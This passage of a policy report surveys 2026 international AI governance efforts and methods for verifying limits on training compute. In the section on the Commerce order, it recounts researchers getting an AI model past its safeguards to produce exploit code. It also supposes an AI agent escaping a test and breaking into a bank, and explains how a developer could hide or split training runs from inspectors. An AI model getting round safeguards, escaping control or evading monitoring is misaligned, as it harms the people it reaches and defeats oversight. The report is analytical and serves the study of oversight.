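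Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open because some governments are wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He hopes the US and China will eventually join. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, which makes the call easier to sign, but it also does less to restrain a race than Hassabis's proposal.

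### How a framework convention would work

A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the climate convention, according to The Irish Times. He also thought AI might need an international institution to set common technical standards.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out general duties and a procedure for adding to them. Countries join it first and negotiate the difficult details later in separate treaties called protocols. A country that joins the convention does not have to accept every protocol.

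The best example is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to cooperate on research and to take appropriate measures, but they set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the century. Members have since tightened the limits several times. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limit on a chemical already on the list, and the new limit binds every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires each country's consent. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside.

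An AI convention could work the same way. Members might first accept a general duty to test frontier models and report serious incidents. A protocol would then define which models the duty covers, perhaps starting with Thomas's computing threshold. Members could lower the threshold by a two-thirds vote as training became more efficient. However, a country such as the US would have to accept that other countries could change the rules for its developers without its agreement.

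The climate convention is a less encouraging example. Governments signed it in 1992, but the first binding emissions targets, agreed in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. The US never ratified the protocol, and in January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention. The ozone negotiations went better partly because few companies made CFCs, substitutes were in sight, and the US, home to the largest producer, pushed for the limits. Few companies make frontier AI either, but they have no substitute that would let them give up a dangerous model without losing money.

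An AI treaty can also contain very little. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began studying the idea of a convention in 2019, and the US, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. Each signatory can choose what measures to take. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who took part in the drafting for civil society, said negotiators had "watered down" the text into broad principles, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. By August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible countries had signed the convention and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras.

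### China's organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only new AI body in this group with its own founding treaty. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It operates outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the signing, according to Caixin Global (2026).

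The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries joined two weeks later, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38. None of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

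WAICO's main job is to spread AI. According to Magliveras's reading of the agreement, it will run a platform that matches countries needing AI with those that can supply it, help members train people, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. It will also help members align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. Its stated purposes include dealing with AI risks, but none of the functions he lists involves inspecting developers or punishing countries that break rules.

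Kenya signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish call, but WAICO may offer it the more immediate benefit. WAICO could help the country get working models and train people to use them, while the call offers little beyond a promise to consider its needs. WAICO could also give China influence without any formal power, because countries that build their services on Chinese models may find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt. South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed both documents, so governments evidently don't see signing both as joining rival camps.

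Members pay yearly contributions, and WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals if its governing council approves. The council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can approve a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members are present. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could approve a decision. Unlike the US in Intelsat's early years, China formally has no extra votes, although it is the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

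The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it, so WAICO could begin with very few members. Magliveras fears that if only two of the three members attended, one vote could decide a matter. A two-thirds majority of two members would require both votes, but his broader worry about a tiny organisation is reasonable.

China ratified the WAICO agreement first, and its foreign ministry said on 9 November that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) on the state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November.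 But it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and names no third country that has ratified, so WAICO may not legally exist yet.

WAICO has held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and condemned the military use of AI, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, which gives the Iranian government's view. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the US to join.

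### The American objection to global governance

Trump told the UN in September that the US would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Days later he explained why he did not want closer cooperation with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

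The administration has a serious case. Most countries in the General Assembly have no frontier developer, so they could vote for strict rules with little effect on their own companies. Rivals could also use inspections to learn American secrets. And rules can delay useful products, which hurts the people who would have used them as well as the developers.

Trump's point about leading applies much better to sharing models than to safety. The US could report that an AI agent had escaped from a test without handing over the agent. The administration already makes some decisions for companies. It examines the most powerful models before release and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them in June, but it objects to other countries having a say in such decisions. It has been willing to deal with countries on terms it can control, for example through a channel for AI incidents agreed with China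 in September and Pax Silica, its supply-chain partnership with selected countries.

### The G20's Carolina Principles

The US put forward its alternative, the Carolina Principles, at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. The principles recommend that countries regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators. They also encourage governments to work with companies on vetting new technologies and to consider the drawbacks of delay, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

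Under the sector-by-sector approach, a medical regulator would judge an AI system that diagnoses patients, and a transport regulator would judge one that drives cars. This uses expertise that governments already have. But nobody would be clearly responsible for judging whether Marlow's general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the main danger that Hassabis and Amodei want a specialised body to assess.

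Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. But the US had barred South Africa from all G20 meetings held under the US presidency, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*, so the agreement was unanimous only among the members present. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, warned at the meeting about attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

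The principles are not binding, and governments interpret them loosely. Less than three weeks later, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission, and Turkey's foreign minister, signed the call to explore a new international institution. China had founded WAICO less than two months before the meeting. These governments could argue that an institution that sets standards or convenes states is not a regulator. But if the principles permit such institutions, American and Chinese acceptance of them is weak evidence of what either country would agree to in a treaty.

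Altman's position was also flexible. At Chapel Hill, he supported the administration's light approach but also raised the need for international standards and oversight. These positions are compatible if his forum only recommends standards, but harder to reconcile if it governs the labs, as he suggested in July.

The G20's leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The leaders may well adopt them, since the ministers have already agreed and no government has to change its laws. A more ambitious agreement on AI looks unlikely. Foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in October, mainly because of wars involving some members, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. Britain takes over the presidency afterwards, and Støre has asked it to take up AI safety, although Britain has not signed his call.

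### Universal membership or a smaller club

The usual argument is that a universal body is more legitimate and a small one is quicker. The table shows what each group had accepted by early December 2026.

| | Who takes part | What they have accepted | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Reports without recommendations | Voted against | Voted for |
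| Norwegian-Finnish call | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Exploring a new institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| WAICO | 38 signatory countries | Cooperation on AI, with yearly contributions | Invited to join | Founder and host |
| Carolina Principles | The G20 without South Africa | Non-binding advice on regulation | Proposed them | Accepted them |

The UN has the advantage in legitimacy, because AI will affect people in countries that will never train a frontier model. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports Guterres's argument that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica. But with one vote per country, governments can help write rules for an industry they don't have, and the countries that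 do have it may refuse to apply them.

The advantage of small groups is less clear on speed. The UN went from a resolution to a working panel and its first brief in about 13 months. WAICO, with far fewer members, took 12 months to go from a proposal to a signed agreement and was still collecting ratifications four months later. The Council of Europe has fewer than a quarter of the UN's members, and its AI convention still had no ratifications seven years after the work began. Speed seems to depend more on a body's requirements for its members than on its size. The UN could set up its panel quickly because the panel had no power over anyone.

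Neither a large forum nor a small one guarantees that the countries with the main developers will take part. The US and China both belong to the UN and the G20, yet they have jointly accepted only the least demanding principles. The Norwegian-Finnish group is more ambitious, but it does not include the US, China, Britain or France. A standard that the US and China had both agreed to would do much more to restrain an AI race than a stricter one that applied to neither.

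The signatories still have some influence. The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and several signatories are valuable markets for American models. If they required the same independent tests for any model sold in their countries, Marlow would have a strong reason to do them even if Washington stayed out, just as foreign airlines have a reason to meet FAA-backed standards. The European Commission would be important to such a plan, but von der Leyen's signature does not commit France, Italy or Poland, which were absent from the call. The signatories would also have to be willing to lose access to Marlow's model if it failed, and they do not say in the call that they are.

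Støre's preference for using the UN and smaller groups together therefore seems sensible. The UN panel can give every country the same evidence, while a few willing governments develop tests and incident reports that others can adopt later. This could improve information and perhaps access. In an emergency, though, even if the willing governments met within a day and agreed that Marlow's model was dangerous, they would still have to ask Washington to stop it.

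## What Washington has arranged instead

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic withdrew both models for every user worldwide, though the US government owned no part of the company. By late November the Trump administration had also asked developers for early access to new models, signed an accord with six companies, joined nine other countries in a declaration on AI supply chains, and agreed with China to exchange warnings about AI incidents. None of these arrangements needed a global rule-making body or a government shareholding.

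| | Who takes part | What they must do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review, 2 June | Developers that volunteer | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | No penalty |
| Commerce order, 12 June | Anthropic | Get a licence before any foreigner uses the two models | Fines and possibly prison |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies | Monitor their models and have auditors check the monitoring | No legal penalty |
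| US-China channel, agreed in September | The US and China | Warn each other of AI incidents | No penalty announced |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten countries | Protect AI technology and its supply chains | No penalty announced |

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

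The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, by David Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government stopped a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than others it left on sale.

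At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

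### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something that previously didn't require one. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

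*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers the letter cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce had used this second power to shut out foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

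It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on the company's servers. The user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

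The government could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so giving access might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

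Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government might have a better argument about the models' answers, since those that help someone carry out a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. However, Commerce's letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer. He considers the legal framework at least plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

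Anthropic had obeyed in the meantime. A wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company will usually comply first and argue afterwards. The government can therefore stop a release faster with an export order than most shareholders could. But such an order works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

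### How allies reacted

Many officials in Europe and Britain took the order as a reminder of how much they depend on American developers, according to The Indian Express. In India, founders and investors debated whether to build more AI at home or rely on open-source models. At the G7 summit five days after the order, President Macron of France said that nobody would pay for American models if they feared losing them at any moment. CEPA, a European policy think tank in Washington, argued that the order had hurt the people defending computer networks and helped Chinese competitors.

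Some European commentators called the order a kill switch aimed at Europe. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagreed, pointing out that Americans lost the models too. It suggested that Commerce had targeted foreigners only because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems the more likely explanation, but a French hospital that had built its security around Fable 5 would still have lost access to it.

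The allies remained open to American leadership. Carney reportedly agreed at the summit that the US could lead a coalition on AI, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Commerce could provide this access through exemptions from the licence requirement, as its letter of 26 June did for named partners. In principle, it could exempt every country that belonged to a forum and followed its rules. Altman's offer of technology to rule-abiding countries would probably work this way in law.

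The offer would not be worth much unless Washington accepted limits on its power to withdraw access, such as a notice period or a hearing before the other members. The threat of withdrawal also weakens each time Washington uses it, because other countries then have another reason to find suppliers elsewhere.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump signed a less strict executive order. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would reduce America's technological lead.

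OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the review can work. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The public got them on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not say what they were, so the public cannot tell whether the changes made the models safer. In the same interview, he said there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports of OpenAI's 5% offer.

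Marlow could refuse such a review, but its managers would remember that Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before OpenAI agreed to a limited release. The possibility of another order is much of the reason developers would comply with the voluntary procedure. Developers have to guess what would prompt one, because the government has not said.

In early July, US officials were negotiating standards with AI companies, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who gets access to them in the US and abroad. But in September, a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its review framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Its members argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing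 a law, and that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews models.

Anthropic has proposed a way to make these decisions less arbitrary. It is drafting a four-question scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of cases where someone gets past a model's safeguards.

1. How much more can the attacker do than with tools that are already available?
2. For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
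3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
4. How easily could someone else find the technique?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A government using the scale would then have had less reason to shut Fable 5 down. The companies benefit from low scores, so somebody else should probably have the final say over the scale. An international forum could do this without power over the companies, and governments would at least be using the same scale when they disagreed about a model.

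### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to four steps:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical threats, and whether a model gets into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
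2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the monitoring too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US was sticking to self-regulation. However, the signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

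The auditors will have a narrow job. Suppose Marlow had signed, and its monitoring showed that the doubtful model could plan a cyberattack on a power grid. An auditor would confirm that the monitoring was working as intended, but Marlow could still release the model because none of the four steps sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The auditor would report to Marlow's board, and the four steps don't require the board to share the report with CAISI or the public.

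Marlow would also choose and pay its auditor. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. No one inspects AI auditors yet, although the developers' planned Standards Authority might. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims, might pursue a company that lied to its customers about its safety checks, but probably not one that hired a lenient auditor.

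On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the four steps. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, described the steps as goals of a "nonbinding accord". The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement in some detail.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
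| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask in January whether Meta has an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to judge the companies against. Those standards are also internal, so the statement leaves room for each company to write its own. The wording is weakest on the board committee, the only one of the four bodies that can overrule a chief executive.

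### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI, from raw materials to chips. The US launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, reports that these six countries and Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026.

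The signatories promise to work together against "economic coercion" and the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also promise to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI depends on. They plan to set up working groups, including one on economic hubs to attract investment. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign later that week, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

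An unnamed source told the newspaper that the declaration does not single out China, but Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups. The declaration came four days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

The declaration might help Marlow keep getting chips and make its models harder to steal, which is part of safe conduct. But it contains no standard for testing a model, and it would not affect Marlow's decision whether to release one. VOA and Korea JoongAng Daily also do not report any penalty for a country that breaks its promises.

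The group could still matter to a future forum, because the chip ban that Trager and colleagues propose would require the main suppliers to act together. If the Dutch sign, the group will include countries that make much of the world's most important chipmaking equipment and memory chips, though not Taiwan. These governments are already learning to coordinate export controls. They would have to agree to use those controls for safety as well as security, and Gulf states that want to buy as many chips as possible might be reluctant.

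### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If one of Marlow's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might think the US had attacked them, and a quick call from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But in mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not working, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to use the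 next summit to work out how the governments would warn each other and share methods of testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Each government gave its own account of the talks on AI, and Trump added to the American one the next day.

- Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
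- The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The official Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
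- Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's claim but much less specific. His version would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither version affects how a company in either country tests or releases a civilian model. The "joint guardrails" might. They would involve the two countries with the leading developers, so if they materialised, they could do more to restrain a race than anything else Washington has arranged.

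Trump's position had changed less than this suggests. He was still rejecting global AI regulation on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He seems willing to accept limits that he negotiates himself with the one country that has comparable developers. But Washington had tightened controls on chips for China only days before the summit, and Beijing was threatening to retaliate. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that he thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

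A warning channel can probably survive such disputes better than inspections, because each government shares only what it chooses to. For the same reason, either government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, and the other might have no way to find out.

### Whether this leaves companies to police themselves

The administration argues that AI is developing quickly, the US is ahead, and poorly designed rules could end that lead. Developers understand their models better than officials do, and a voluntary standard can change as soon as a better test is available, while a law might take years to amend. The accord's signatories also hold each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left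 other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Supporters can also point out that the government has more than promises to rely on. It stopped Anthropic's models in June and got OpenAI to delay and change its own. If officials learned that an audit had found something alarming, they could act the same day.

Critics doubt that companies will put safety first when it costs them money. Shortly before the accord, Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers need to make decisions in the public interest. Under the accord, Marlow's directors, who answer to its shareholders, would decide whether an auditor's findings justified delaying a valuable product. Officials might never hear about the findings, in which case their power to act would be of little use.

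Lawyers tend to make a different criticism, that Washington has few options between a voluntary promise and an emergency ban. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to one-off private orders that leave the public uninformed. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for deciding when the government can switch off a model. Intermediate measures, such as requiring more tests or limiting a model to certain customers, would let officials respond to a moderate risk without cutting off everybody. Officials got OpenAI to accept a limit on customers in June, but had to rely on informal pressure.

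This discretion also makes favouritism possible. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to cut the company off. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but any developer would conclude that good relations with the White House are an advantage. Critics of state shareholding fear this kind of influence, which arose here without the government owning any shares. A published standard applied to every developer would do more to prevent it than avoiding state ownership would.

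Foreign governments have no formal say in most of these arrangements. Germany cannot ask to see the audit of an American model that its hospitals use. Kenya, which belongs to neither Pax Silica nor the G7, would learn of a dangerous model only if Washington or the developer chose to tell it.

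## Whether an AI forum could check and enforce its rules

A forum could entitle Germany and Kenya to reports about American models, but the reports would be of little use unless someone outside the developer could check them. To enforce even a simple rule, such as no training run above 10^26 operations without prior testing, inspectors would need to know who was training a model, how much computing the run took, and whether the tests had happened.

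Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule requiring "prior testing" would have to mean tests on the developer's previous model, probably with more tests at set points during the training run. The forum would also have to count all the computation that goes into a model. Otherwise Marlow could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save its work, and call the next 9 × 10^25 a separate run.

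### How large the run would be

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Doing 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take roughly 29,000 chips. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer.

| Length of the run | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 50 days | 58,000 |
| 100 days | 29,000 |
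| 200 days | 14,500 |
| One year | 7,900 |

If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the 100-day run needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. A single site drawing that much power would be hard to hide, but Marlow could spread the chips over several sites or rent them from cloud companies abroad.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American institute RAND, explains why inspectors should track chips. Electricity has too many other uses to track instead, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find. The paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it applies to every row of the table.

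### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear safeguards. For Marlow, it would require inspectors to establish four facts:

- Marlow's records are true. If it declares a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, it did not really use 1.2 × 10^26.
- The declared run followed the rule, with the required tests and acceptable results.
- Marlow's known data centres did no other large run.
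- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips to do the same work.

Baker and colleagues judge the strength of the whole system by the weakest of these checks, because a cheat needs only one gap. For example, even excellent tests would achieve little if nobody had counted the chips.

A flat ban would spare inspectors from judging tests, but they would still have to find AI chips and work out what they were being used for. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI development above an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The institute's researchers call their numerical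 thresholds guesses. They suggest that governments could leave such details to later agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to each country and the IAEA.

### Ways of checking

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each advanced chip, and inspectors could visit data centres to check a random sample. If Marlow owned 100,000 registered chips and used 29,000 of them for a secret run, an inspector who picked ten at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If a country used 29,000 out of a million chips, around 100 random checks would give a 95% chance. But the registry would miss smuggled chips, and the inspector must be able to tell what a chip has been computing, which ordinary chips don't record.

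In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs that much of the later work builds on. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep its training data and code. Inspectors would re-run a few stretches of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched. Re-running 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2,900 chips for ten days, on machines that both the developer and the inspectors trusted.

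The chip also has to prove that its records are genuine. Some chips already have secure boot, a feature that allows only approved system software to run. That software can sign each record with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors run a test on an encrypted model and receive only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

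But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Governments would also have to trust the chip's maker, and China might distrust records from an American chip, just as the United States would distrust records from a Huawei chip.

Inspectors could avoid some of this by attaching their own devices to existing chips. A network tap would copy data passing between chips, and a power sensor would show roughly how hard they were working. The estimate would have to be very accurate, because in a data centre with 500,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 25,000, nearly enough for the whole run.

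Evaluators who work inside the company can see whether the tests took place and question the people who ran them. But they depend on what the company shows them, and an evaluator at its headquarters might never hear about a data centre in another country. Evaluators could also learn trade secrets that an automatic test would not reveal.

A forum could learn of violations from whistleblowers without any new technology, and a training run on 29,000 chips involves enough people that one of them might object. But a small, loyal team could keep quiet, and an engineer who reported a secret government project might go to prison. Inspectors could also interview staff. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites, but they might refuse to show other countries how they found them.

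| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns enough chips for the run | Misses smuggled and unregistered chips | Could start now, with new laws |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Doesn't show what they have computed | Could start now, if governments let inspectors in |
| Satellite images | Large new buildings and power lines | Show nothing of the work inside | Available now, as a supplement |
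| Power sensors and network taps | How much computing the chips do, and perhaps what kind | Large margins of error, and tampering | Need development |
| Logs signed by the chip | Which model the chip trained, and on what | Hacking, and makers that other countries distrust | Basic features exist; secure versions need development |
| On-site evaluators | Whether tests took place and what they found | See only what the company shows them | Available now |
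| Protected whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Somebody has to speak up | Available now |

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but these are still far from a working system. They think a determined state could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until much more research is done. A forum that opened in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on registries, visits and people. These methods would probably detect violations by a careless company, but might not detect those of a government that had planned its deception for years.

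Monitoring could also endanger lawful work, because whoever controls a chip feature that blocks banned programs could use it to block lawful ones. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the feature.

### Why a computation threshold wears out

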